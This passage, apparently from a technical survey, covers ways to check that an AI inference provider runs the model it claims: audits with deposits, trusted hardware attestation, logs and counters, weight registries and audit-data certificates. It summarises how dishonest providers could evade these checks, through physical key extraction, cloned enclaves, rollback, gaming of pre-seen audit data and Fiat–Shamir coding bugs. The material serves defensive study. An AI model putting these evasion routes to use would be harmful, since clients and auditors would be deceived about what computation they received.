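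*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. The referee first finds the earliest training or inference step at which the providers differ, then the first operator within it, such as a matrix product. With fewer than 100 hashes at each level, sending them all is quicker than searching by halves. If the providers disagree about which operator comes next, the referee consults the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, it traces that input back to the committed weights or to an earlier output. It recomputes the operator only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Recomputing the operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

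Honest providers' results must match to the last bit, because otherwise a rounding difference would start a dispute. Verde therefore includes a library, RepOps, that makes every GPU perform additions in the same order. RepOps made inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98 per cent longer, and it supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Two providers together therefore use about four times the GPU time of ordinary inference. Arun and colleagues compared Verde with proofs that took at least 10,000 times as long as the computation. Sable has since reduced that to between 41 and 50 times, so Verde's advantage is now much smaller.

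The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If both are dishonest and their answers differ, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. If both return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute. This could happen even if they never communicate, since two providers that save money by running the same cheaper model with the same seed would produce identical text.

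### Random audits and deposits

Running every job twice is wasteful if most providers are honest. A network can instead rerun a random fraction of jobs and make each provider put down a deposit, or stake, that it loses if caught cheating.

Let q be the chance that an auditor reruns a given response, g the provider's saving from faking it, and L its loss if the audit exposes the fake. The provider keeps g with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so its expected gain is (1 − q)g − qL. Cheating does not pay if

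qL > (1 − q)g.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* gives this condition in another form. Suppose an honest response costs 1 unit to compute, a cheaper model saves 0.6 of that, and 1 per cent of responses are audited. For cheating to be unprofitable, the provider's loss from each exposed fake, L, must satisfy 0.01L > 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. L must therefore exceed 59.4, which is about what the provider spends on 60 honest responses.

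This figure assumes that every audit of a fake exposes it. If an audit exposes a fake with probability d, qd replaces q in the condition. At the 2 in 29 that Alimoğlu measured with the fixed threshold, L would have to exceed about 870. The stricter rule with three reruns caught 19 of 29 fakes, so L would only have to exceed 91, but it also rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. At that rate, with L at 91, mistaken penalties would cost an honest provider about 18 per cent of what it spends on computing. A network that relies on large deposits therefore needs a check that hardly ever fails an honest provider.

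Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, build a network around this kind of audit. One server answers the request. With probability p, the protocol sends the same request to a second server chosen at random, and the user compares hashes of the two answers. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on who was wrong. Let C be the cost of computing an answer, R the reward for one, S the penalty, and r the share of servers that the first server's operator controls. Honesty is the best strategy if

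p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

Faking an answer is unprofitable if the expected loss from being caught exceeds the expected saving from escaping. A server that escapes saves C, the cost of the computation. If caught, it loses the penalty S and the profit it would have made, which is the payment R minus C, so its loss is L = S + R − C. An audit fails to catch it if the second server belongs to the same operator. If this happens with probability r, an audit rate of p is effectively p(1 − r). With R = 1.2C, S = 150C and r = 10 per cent, the network needs to audit only 0.735 per cent of requests to make faking unprofitable.

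### Checkers who skip the work or collude

Some networks rely on volunteers to look for fraud in return for a bounty. If every server is honest, volunteers earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Zhang and Wang calculate that at equilibrium, with the same reward and penalty and a net bounty of 100C, servers cheat on about 1 per cent of requests and are almost never caught. A client who sends 50 requests a day would receive an undetected fake about every two days. Zhang and Wang's protocol avoids this by triggering the audits itself.

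Collusion raises the required audit rate only slightly, to about 0.94 per cent if one operator controls 30 per cent of the servers. But a verdict requires two thirds of the votes, so an operator with more than a third of the servers could block one. The operator's share, r, is also hard to know because anyone may join the network.

Zhang and Wang also assume that two servers' answers match only if both servers are honest or they collude. This is doubtful because their network uses repeatable arithmetic and a shared seed, so two servers that independently ran the same smaller model would also match. Both would collect the full reward while spending less on computation. An auditor that has the right weights and reruns some requests would expose them.

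Paid verifiers can also skip the work, since approving everything is usually correct. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses several verifiers at random for each request and has them rerun it by prefill. Each must commit to its activations before seeing the provider's, then reveal the values at positions the protocol picks at random. A verifier that did no work cannot supply the right values and loses its stake. Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1 per cent of inference, but in their timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, prefill took 33 milliseconds and inference 1,278, or about 2.6 per cent.

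A small committee can have a dishonest majority by chance. If 30 per cent of a large network is dishonest, this happens to a random committee of five 16 per cent of the time. VeriLLM lets a provider appeal a rejection to a larger committee, and if the appeal succeeds, those who voted against the provider lose their stakes. Wang and colleagues argue that this protects honest providers as long as most of the network is honest. Appeals protect the client less, because a provider has no reason to appeal when a dishonest committee approves its false answer. An honest verifier would then have to prove the error cryptographically, which takes extra computation.

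### Rerunning the month's responses

If model A has open weights and the provider used seeds known to the client, the client in the example can rerun all 1,000 responses. At 4,096 tokens each, they come to about 4.1 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the whole check would cost around $10 to $20, compared with $64 for Sable's proofs.

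The number of the 50 false claims this exposes depends on how model B differs from A. If B is a different model, nearly all of them should stand out. If B is a 4-bit copy of A, a 300-token response is usually long enough to reveal the substitution, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would also flag nine or ten of the 950 genuine responses. If B differs only in the precision of its cache, many responses will be too short to distinguish the two individually. Pooling the whole month's responses would not help much, because the 50 false ones would be mixed with 950 genuine ones.

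Suppose a prover falsifies 50 of 1,000 outputs. Rerunning a random 100 would almost certainly include at least one of the 50. With a 1 per cent audit, which reruns only ten, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and deterrence depends mostly on the size of the penalty.

If model A is closed, the provider has to let an auditor run the weights. The auditor could expose the false claims just as well if it received the right responses. If the provider sent only the 100 records it had chosen, all of them would pass, apart from any false alarms.

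## The case for trusted hardware

An auditor can rerun a closed model only if the provider shares the weights. Trusted hardware avoids the need to share them. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates code and data from whoever operates the machine. The processor signs a statement of which code it loaded, and the client checks the signature without rerunning the model.

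Supporters of TEEs mostly point to their speed. Full proofs take dozens of times as much computing as the inference they cover, random openings test only a small part of each trace, and rerunning every response takes a sizeable share of the original computing time. A well-configured TEE adds a few per cent. Today it is the only mechanism that could cover every step of every response from a large closed model with an overhead a commercial service might accept. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) chose TEEs for checking safety tests partly because proofs of inference were orders of magnitude slower.

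In return, the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's ability to keep its operator out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a system in which the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to deceive a user. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the result. But the provider in the example may own its servers, so the chip would have to resist the party the client suspects.

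### From the chip to the answer

Remote attestation is the procedure for checking a TEE from a distance. For one answer from model A, it could go as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives signing keys from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. This is called measured boot. The hashes go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite: a new hash h changes a register's value from r to Hash(r‖h).
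3. The client sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The chip signs a report containing the register values, the nonce and a public key that the TEE created at start-up.
5. The client follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, then compares the register values with those of software it trusts.
6. The model server, running inside the TEE, hashes the weights as it loads them. It signs that hash, the prompt and the answer with the private key that matches the one in the report.

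Each link answers a separate doubt, so the client loses something different if one is missing.

| Link | What the client cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Whether a real chip signed the report |
| Measurement of every layer | Whether an unmeasured layer changed the others |
| Published or inspected code | What the measured program does |
| Nonce | Whether the report is current |
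| TEE's public key in the report | Whether the answer came from the machine that sent the report |
| Hash of the weights | Which model ran |
| Signature on prompt and answer | Whether this answer belongs to this prompt |

The certificate chain has more steps than the list shows. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes the chain for Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. One Intel program on the server creates the key that signs reports. A second Intel program certifies that key using another key, derived from the chip's secrets and firmware version. Intel certifies this second key. Anyone who extracts the first key can sign reports about software that never ran.

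Providers of closed models will find the code link hardest to supply. A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. If the source is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that a single person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. But AI companies treat much of their serving software as a trade secret. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fully transparent attestation would require sharing all the deployment code, and often proprietary libraries and models too. A provider could show the code to an auditor instead, but its clients would then have to trust the auditor.

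Measured boot also doesn't cover weights that the server loads later, so the server has to hash them. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, a TEE first runs an agreed set of tests on a model and publishes the score with the hash of the weights. The TEE that later serves clients hashes its own weights and stops if the result differs from the published hash. Every answer comes with an attestation that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and the test score. Before the tests, a TEE can optionally quantize the model itself and attest which original the copy came from, so a provider can serve the cheaper version openly.

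*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a hash of the applicant's original file and a trusted timestamp. An applicant can then confirm that the approved model processed the file as submitted, using the approved scoring rules and prompt, before anyone disputed the result.

Signing each answer takes little time. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), signing in batches with a key held inside the TEE took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per participant. That was 13 to 18 times faster than requesting a hardware attestation for each participant.

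The client also needs reliable software to check the reports, which every chip maker formats differently. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lets the party being checked supply the checking program along with its report. Because that program could return a false result, the verifier runs it in a sandbox and includes the program's hash in the result, so that the client can reject any program it does not recognise. The extra delay was under 3 milliseconds for AMD chips. TrustMee assumes that the hardware never signs a false report.

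Attestation can cover an AI agent's actions as well as a model's answers. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a test environment in which regulators can follow what an agent does without seeing the model's weights. A monitor inside the TEE blocks any action that a policy written for the user's request does not allow. The signed record includes the hash of the weights and a sequence number for each action. Attestation added less than 1 per cent to the running time on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. A language model assesses whether each action complies with the regulations, and the record proves what the model's output was but not that it was correct. KNOX does not cover attacks by anyone with physical access to the server.

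### The overhead on current GPUs

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the TEE has to extend beyond the main processor. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, the GPU encrypts its connection to the main processor's TEE and produces its own attestation.

Early tests on the H100 found a tolerable slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared ordinary and confidential modes on one GPU at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. At a fixed rate of requests, the ordinary server produced 17.7 per cent more tokens than the confidential one with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21.1 per cent more with a 30-billion-parameter model. In confidential mode, the first token took 21.8 and 27.8 per cent longer to arrive, respectively. On the newer H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) also found an overhead, which was high for short prompts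 and small batches and fell as both grew.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces most of the remaining performance loss to software. Each instruction that the processor sends to a B200 GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it crosses an encrypted channel. One common server sends about 185 of these instructions per generation step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay.

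A second server lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed, this time because the GPU sat idle while each new token travelled back to the processor. With patched software and a 72-billion-parameter model, the loss was indistinguishable from zero in the main test and 6.5 per cent at worst. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight, which also have to encrypt the traffic between them. Replies of only 256 tokens raised the loss on eight GPUs to 14 per cent.

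Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low figures, though they say that Nvidia reports similar ones. They measured speed and assumed that the hardware was secure. Outsiders have trouble testing that assumption because, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GPU side is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Shumailov and colleagues add that, unlike processors with TEEs, the H100 and H200 do not keep the contents of their own memory confidential.

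### The Double-Blind Evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Google DeepMind has used attestation to let outsiders test a model whose weights they could not see. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks.

Google wanted to keep the weights and the code that runs them secret, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts, because a company that has seen a test can train on it, even by accident. The evaluators used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, that no model had processed. Both sides sent this material over encrypted connections into a TEE with one H100 on Google's cloud, and AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. A rehearsal in 2024, with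 Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of data.

The attestation covered the software inside the TEE, including PySyft, a program that runs submitted code only after both parties approve it. The design partly addresses the problem of secret code by letting each party black out the sensitive parts of its program, provided that these parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

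The trial fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluators could not inspect or restrict all the code, because removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system to the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

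The evaluators mainly wanted secrecy, and the trial shows that two organisations can arrange it for a commercial model with current equipment. The trial provides less evidence about whether a client could catch a dishonest provider, because Google supplied the model, the data centre, some code that nobody else had read and the service that checked the report. An evaluator who suspected Google of loading a different model would have had to rely on Google for much of the evidence.

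### Attacks that need the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs, named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server, and the equipment is cheap. The Battering RAM device costs $50, according to SecurityWeek, and the one for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The first two attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on servers with current memory and affects both Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted attestation keys, some of them from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's GPU attestation depends on the processor's, so the researchers could also use these keys to defeat it and run AI workloads without TEE protection.

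The manufacturers replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its response to the first two attacks, Intel (2025) offers a memory setting on recent processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises clients to find out how well the owner guards the machines they rely on. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to how processors encrypt memory. A full fix needs new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for in 2026.

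An attack from April 2026 needs no physical access. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a malicious cloud company could infer some of a protected machine's data from how the machine uses shared resources such as the cache. Intel says that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this. TDXRay mainly threatens secrecy, whereas a stolen attestation key undermines the evidence.

The 2025 attacks, though labelled "out of scope", matter for verifying inference because a provider that runs its own data centre has the physical access they require. Unlike a cryptographic proof, a TEE stops being sound once the machine's operator opens the case and tampers with the hardware, and nobody can quantify how likely that is. Once a provider has extracted a key, it can attest that any answer came from model A, and the client's check will accept it.

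### Whether custody solves the problem

If physical access is the weakness, it helps to know who has it. The cloud company Phala points out that an ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine is running, but not where the machine is or who has access to it.

Several schemes now also let a client check a chip's location. Every chip has a unique identifier, and a cloud company can publish or sign a list of the ones in its data centres. The client compares the identifier in the attestation with the list. A key stolen from a machine outside those data centres fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip that is not on the list. Google offers a public registry for its TDX machines, which Flashbots, a company that builds on TEEs, has added to its checking software. Intel has a scheme for any owner of its chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Sakurai's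 version covers Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check.

Rezabek and colleagues bind the attestation to a second security chip that the data centre vouches for. They acknowledge that this assumes the data centre is a disinterested party that stands to lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

That assumption is reasonable if the provider rents its machines. A start-up that sells access to model A from Google's cloud has no way to open Google's servers, and Google gains nothing if the start-up secretly uses model B. Google's custody of the servers rules out the known physical attacks, as long as the two companies do not collude. But the largest AI companies often run models in data centres that they or their close partners control. For them, a certificate that the machine belongs to the provider shows that the party the client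 distrusts has physical access to it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as trusted. A client could insist that an independent company hold the servers. Otherwise it is relying on the provider's reputation, as it would with a signed receipt.

### A genuine run is not the only run

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation covers only one run. It shows that a given program, running on a genuine chip, produced a given output, but not how many other times the program ran or what the provider did on machines without a TEE.

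Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. Attestation would have made the published score more credible without revealing the other 26. Similarly, a provider could run an attested safety test ten times with different random seeds and send the regulator only the best result. The attestation would still be accurate if the test allows any seed.

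The chips provide little help with this. Briongos, Karame and colleagues studied Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE that protects single programs, in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026). SGX does not limit how many copies of a program an operator may start on one machine, and Intel acknowledges that the copies cannot be told apart. Of 72 published applications, 14 were insecure if the operator ran several copies. With a database, for example, two clients could connect to different copies, both properly attested, and see different contents.

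### Counters and the rollback problem

One way to expose missing records is to have the TEE sign each response with the next number in a sequence. If a provider then shows only responses 1 to 40 and 61 to 100, a verifier can tell that 20 are missing.

However, the TEE has to keep track of the last number, and it loses its memory when the server restarts. It can save the number to disk in encrypted form, but the operator controls the disk. Encryption prevents the operator from reading or altering the file, but not from supplying an old copy, which security researchers call a rollback. If the TEE has numbered 500 responses and restarts from a file saved after 400, it will give out 401 to 500 a second time, and the provider will hold two genuine records for each of those numbers.

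A hardware counter that can only go up prevents rollback. The TEE saves the counter's value with its own state and compares the two after a restart. If the saved value is 400 and the counter is at 500, the file is out of date. However, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a TEE cannot distinguish a rollback from a crash. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the file is saved, an honest server appears to have rolled back its state.

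Suitable counters are also scarce. *CRISP* (2024) describes Intel's former counters as too slow and too limited in use to be practical, and says those in separate security chips have similar problems. According to Briongos and colleagues, cloud machines with SGX have none, and *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) reports that commercial TEEs rarely offer them.

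A counter does not rule out extra copies either. Three of the 14 insecure applications that Briongos and colleagues found already used one. One secure application reserved every counter on the machine at startup, which left none for a second copy but also none for any other program. The researchers' tool, CloneBuster, detects copies by how they compete for the processor's cache. It was highly accurate in tests, but it covers only one machine, and a large provider has thousands.

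### Logs outside the provider's control

Numbering works better if the numbers are immediately placed beyond the provider's control. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for groups of AI agents. Recorders separate from the agents sit at five points, including every call to a model, and keep their signing keys in a TEE. Each recorder numbers and hash-chains the entries for its channel and continuously publishes a hash of them to a public log that nobody can rewrite. An omission then shows up as a gap as soon as the next entry arrives. Before the system starts, its operator must also publish a list of the channels with recorders and those known to lack them. The guarantee covers only the recorded channels, because activity elsewhere leaves no gap. HANSARD's inventors have yet to test the design at scale.

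*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses a similar method for a single audit. An AI auditor inside a TEE queries the provider's private data on a client's behalf, then signs the number of questions and a hash chain of the transcript. Nobody can later remove a question from that session's record, but the count does not show whether there were other sessions.

A log's value as evidence depends on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no combination of signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on a party's own log entries can establish that the party did nothing else. The proof is that an action the party never recorded changes neither its entries nor the checkpoint, so both still pass verification. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the software that ran the agent exposed none of them, and a log kept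 outside that software exposed all 28.

The operator of an outside log can also withhold entries. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that returns ten receipts when twenty exist. Each of the ten comes with a valid proof that it is in the log, but nothing shows that the other ten exist. One remedy is to send every receipt to several independent logs, since all of their operators would have to collude to hide it.

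These remedies reveal gaps in what passed through the TEE. The provider can still choose which work to send there, though public randomness and fixed rules for naming runs can limit that choice. Detecting work done elsewhere requires other kinds of checks alongside the TEE.

### Attestation for the 1,000 responses

Suppose the contract requires an attestation, with the hash of model A's weights, for each of the 1,000 responses. Signing all 1,000 attestations would take about half a second at the speeds measured for *Trusted Model Environment*, and the TEE would slow the service by a few per cent. This overhead would be too small to justify attesting only 100 responses.

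If the hardware is secure, a client with all 1,000 responses will find the 50 false claims immediately, because a TEE that loaded model B would report a different hash and an ordinary server could not produce a valid attestation. If the provider owns the machines and has extracted a key, all 1,000 responses will pass, and checking more would not help. Attestation is therefore strong evidence when the provider rents its servers from a disinterested company, but much weaker when it runs its own.

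An auditor who receives only the 100 chosen records learns that those 100 are genuine. If the TEE numbered its responses and an outside log holds the latest number, the auditor also sees that the TEE signed 950 responses and that 850 are missing. The 50 responses from model B never passed through the TEE, so they leave no gap in the numbering. The auditor can detect them only by comparing the 950 signed responses with the 1,000 that the provider claims, and only if the provider used a single TEE or the auditor has a complete list of the provider's TEEs.

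## Whether an accepted proof establishes what the client wants to know

Even if the provider in the example proves all 1,000 responses with valid proofs and the client accepts every one, the client may not have received the model it paid for, and the model may not be as good as advertised. Both claims go beyond what the provider proved, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
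|---|---|---|
| The output came from the committed weights | A full proof, random openings, a rerun or an attestation | Which model the weights belong to |
| The committed weights are the advertised model | A match with a public registry, or an auditor's inspection of the weights | How well the model works |
| The model behaves well on new inputs | A test on data drawn after the provider committed to the model | How it behaves on inputs unlike the test data |

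A verifier that reruns an open model learns which model produced the output, because the verifier chose the weights. A cryptographic proof or an attestation ties the output only to a commitment or a hash, which does not identify the model by itself.

### What a registry of weights can settle

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) calls the guarantee of a zero-knowledge inference proof "commitment-relative". The public statement consists of an architecture (including the number of layers and their widths), a prompt, an answer and a commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes that architecture produce that answer from that prompt. The weights could belong to any model with the declared architecture.

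A public registry of weight hashes, like the one Solberg requires for Sable, can connect a commitment to a named model. If the model is open, anyone can check its entry. A 4-bit copy has a different hash from the 16-bit original, so the registry needs a separate entry for each numerical format, which prevents a provider from passing off one format as another.

Nobody outside the company can recompute the hash of a closed model, so the registry can record only which hash the provider published, under what name and when. Clients can still confirm that they all received the same commitment and notice if it changes during the month. But the provider could have registered model B's weights as "model A" from the start, and all 1,000 responses would then come with valid proofs. To rule this out, the client needs someone who has examined or tested the weights to vouch for their hash.

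### Declared size and actual work

Clients often judge a closed model by its number of parameters, and some pricing schemes depend on it. Gong and colleagues show that committed weights can satisfy a proof while needing far less computation than the declared size implies. A valid proof may still seem to confirm the size, because the architecture is part of the public statement. They quote glossaries in which two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, describe these proofs as covering a model's size and parameters.

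They don't regard this as a fault in the proof system, since the answer is still exactly what the committed weights produce. They also exclude open models and services tied to a reference model, because their weights have to match something the client can check.

None of the remedies they discuss fully solves this problem for closed models. A provider could prove that its weights have some structural property, such as not being trivial, but this adds a lot of work, and other weights that need little computation might also have the property. Auditors could send difficult prompts that appear only in audits, which makes cheating riskier without ruling it out. A TEE could attest that the hardware carried out the whole declared computation, but the client gains nothing if the extra computation doesn't improve the answers.

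Most buyers care about model size as a sign of quality, so they would do better to ask about quality directly. A buyer could ask for test scores tied to the commitment, the same commitment with every response, and new tests whenever the commitment changes. It could then pay according to the scores. If model B, registered as model A, performs as well as the contract promises, the buyer has lost little. A regulator whose rules depend on size has a harder task because benchmark scores are a poor guide to parameter count, as Gong and colleagues point out. It would probably have to inspect the weights.

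### Certificates that cover only the test data

Several cryptographic schemes let a provider commit to a closed model and prove in zero knowledge that it is accurate or fair enough on an audit dataset. Each later response comes with a proof against the same commitment, so the provider can't switch to another model.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such a certificate can be badly misleading. One model passed with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30 per cent on fresh data from the same distribution. In fairness tests, models gave men and women favourable results at almost the same rate on the audit data, but on other data they gave favourable results to nearly everyone of one sex and almost no one of the other.

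The cryptography worked as designed and the certified scores were genuine, but the provider had seen some or all of the audit data before committing to its model. Two standard statistical tests that compare training data with audit data regularly failed to detect a problem. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple comparisons, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Still, a proof about a fixed dataset does not depend on how the model behaves on other data, so the same gap exists for language models.

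Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the certificate depended on data the provider supplied. The other three did not specify when the provider would see the audit data, but their suggested datasets were public, so a provider would already know them.

The remaining three schemes avoid the problem. In one, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test set, and both put down a deposit. If the provider can't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. The other two schemes check fairness on clients' own queries while the service is running.

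### Commit to the model, then draw the data

Luck and colleagues propose a security definition that covers new inputs as well as the audit data. Let h be the model and D the distribution of inputs that the auditor cares about. The definition uses three tests, shown here for accuracy, where t is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is a margin:

- F(h) = 1 if the model's true error rate on D is at most t. This is the property the auditor wants.
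- f(h, S) = 1 if the error rate on a sample S is at most t + δ. This is what the auditor can measure.
- F̃(h) = 1 if the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. This is what a pass guarantees.

The margin is necessary because a finite sample can't distinguish a model just inside the limit from one just outside it. A secure protocol must be complete, binding and zero-knowledge in the usual senses for the statement F(h) = 1. Completeness allows an honest provider to fail with a small probability p, and binding covers any committed training data as well as the model.

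The definition adds a fourth property, relaxed knowledge soundness. Suppose a provider, honest or not, passes with probability p_acc. An efficient procedure that can run and rewind the provider's program must be able to extract, with probability at least p_acc − κ, a model that matches the commitment and satisfies F̃. The only other output allowed is two different openings of the commitment, which the commitment's binding property rules out in practice.

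In practice, a provider committed to a model that fails F̃ can pass with a probability of only about κ. Earlier schemes had a similar guarantee, but only for the model's score on the audit dataset.

The repaired protocol meets this definition by fixing the order of events:

1. The provider draws a random string ρ and sends the auditor the commitment Commit(h; ρ).
2. The auditor draws n fresh items independently from D and sends them to the provider.
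3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test f on those items.
4. The auditor accepts or rejects, and the commitment identifies the certified model from then on.

Luck and colleagues prove that this works with any suitable commitment and proof system, provided f rarely gives the wrong result. If f fails a good model with probability at most p_fnr, the protocol's completeness error is p_fnr. If f passes a model that fails F̃ with probability at most p_fpr, the protocol's knowledge error is the proof system's own knowledge error plus p_fpr.

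For accuracy, both probabilities are at most 2exp(−2nδ²), where n is the number of items and δ is the margin. With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, each is below 0.1 per cent. An auditor who wants 95 per cent accuracy would then set the pass mark at 93 per cent. A model that is truly 95 per cent accurate will almost certainly pass, and one below 91 per cent will almost certainly fail. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound takes four times as many items.

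### How much fresh data proves

A smaller example shows why the order matters. Suppose an auditor sets a pass mark of 95 per cent, and the committed model has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. On n fresh items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by d or more to

exp(−2nd²).

With n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, this bound is exp(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. The real chance is below one in ten million. The bound is so much higher because Hoeffding's inequality does not make full use of the fact that each answer is either right or wrong.

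The inequality requires the items to be independent of the model. If the provider knew the 1,000 items before committing to a model, it could choose one that answers all of them correctly and does badly on everything else, and that model would be certain to pass. A larger audit set would not help if the provider knew those items too. Even with fresh items, the 0.7 per cent applies to one attempt, so the auditor also has to keep track of failed attempts.

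Fresh tests can expose large differences in quality, but they are poor at identifying a model. Suppose the original model is 95 per cent accurate, a cheaper copy is 94.5 per cent accurate, and the pass mark is halfway between. By the same bound, the test would need about 370,000 items to keep the copy's chance of passing below 1 per cent. Comparing weights or activations is therefore a better way for a client to check whether the provider has quantized the model.

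Tests of fairness need enough items from each group. Luck and colleagues apply their protocol to demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each of two groups a favourable result. If only 50 of 1,000 items come from one group, the bound on the probability of overstating that group's rate by 5 percentage points is 78 per cent, which is almost useless.

Proving the results for a large model takes a lot of computation but is feasible. FlashProve's default setting, which checks a single token, would suit a multiple-choice exam. At its reported batch speed, 10,000 questions would take about 26 hours on one H100. The auditor would see the answers and could mark them itself.

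Obtaining the questions may be harder, because an audit normally reveals them to the provider and the auditor can't safely reuse them. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, checking real queries during the service, or using secure multiparty computation, in which two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The guarantee also covers only the distribution the auditor sampled. A model certified on exam questions could still be bad at summarising contracts, so a random sample of clients' own prompts, used with permission, might be a better test.

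The protocol does not yet cover some properties, such as differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Certifying differential privacy requires evidence about data that the provider chose, and an auditor can't replace those data with a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave a full solution to future work.

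### Fiat–Shamir in theory and in code

A certificate gives the client no assurance if the verifier accepts false proofs. One source of this risk is the Fiat–Shamir method, which uses a hash to generate the challenges. Security theorems such as Solberg's for Sable treat this hash as a random function, but a real hash is a fixed, public program.

In 2025, cryptographers published new attacks on the Fiat-Shamir protocol. According to Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the attacks apply only in highly contrived situations and are unlikely to lead to practical ones, but they rule out a general proof of the protocol's security. They probably pose little risk to a client checking a standard language model.

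Programming mistakes are a more immediate concern. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a working verifier that became insecure because its code computed one challenge incorrectly. They note that programmers often depart from the standard method for speed.

*Unfaithful claims*, by Sheoran and Wik, reports the same type of mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the software generated challenges before it had hashed all the values the prover claimed. This broke the rule that a prover must commit to its claims before it learns the challenge, so the verifier could accept a proof of a false statement.

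The developers have since fixed all six. Four fixes took less than a week. The other two took about three and four months, and the last came in March 2026. Each fix needed only one or two lines of code.

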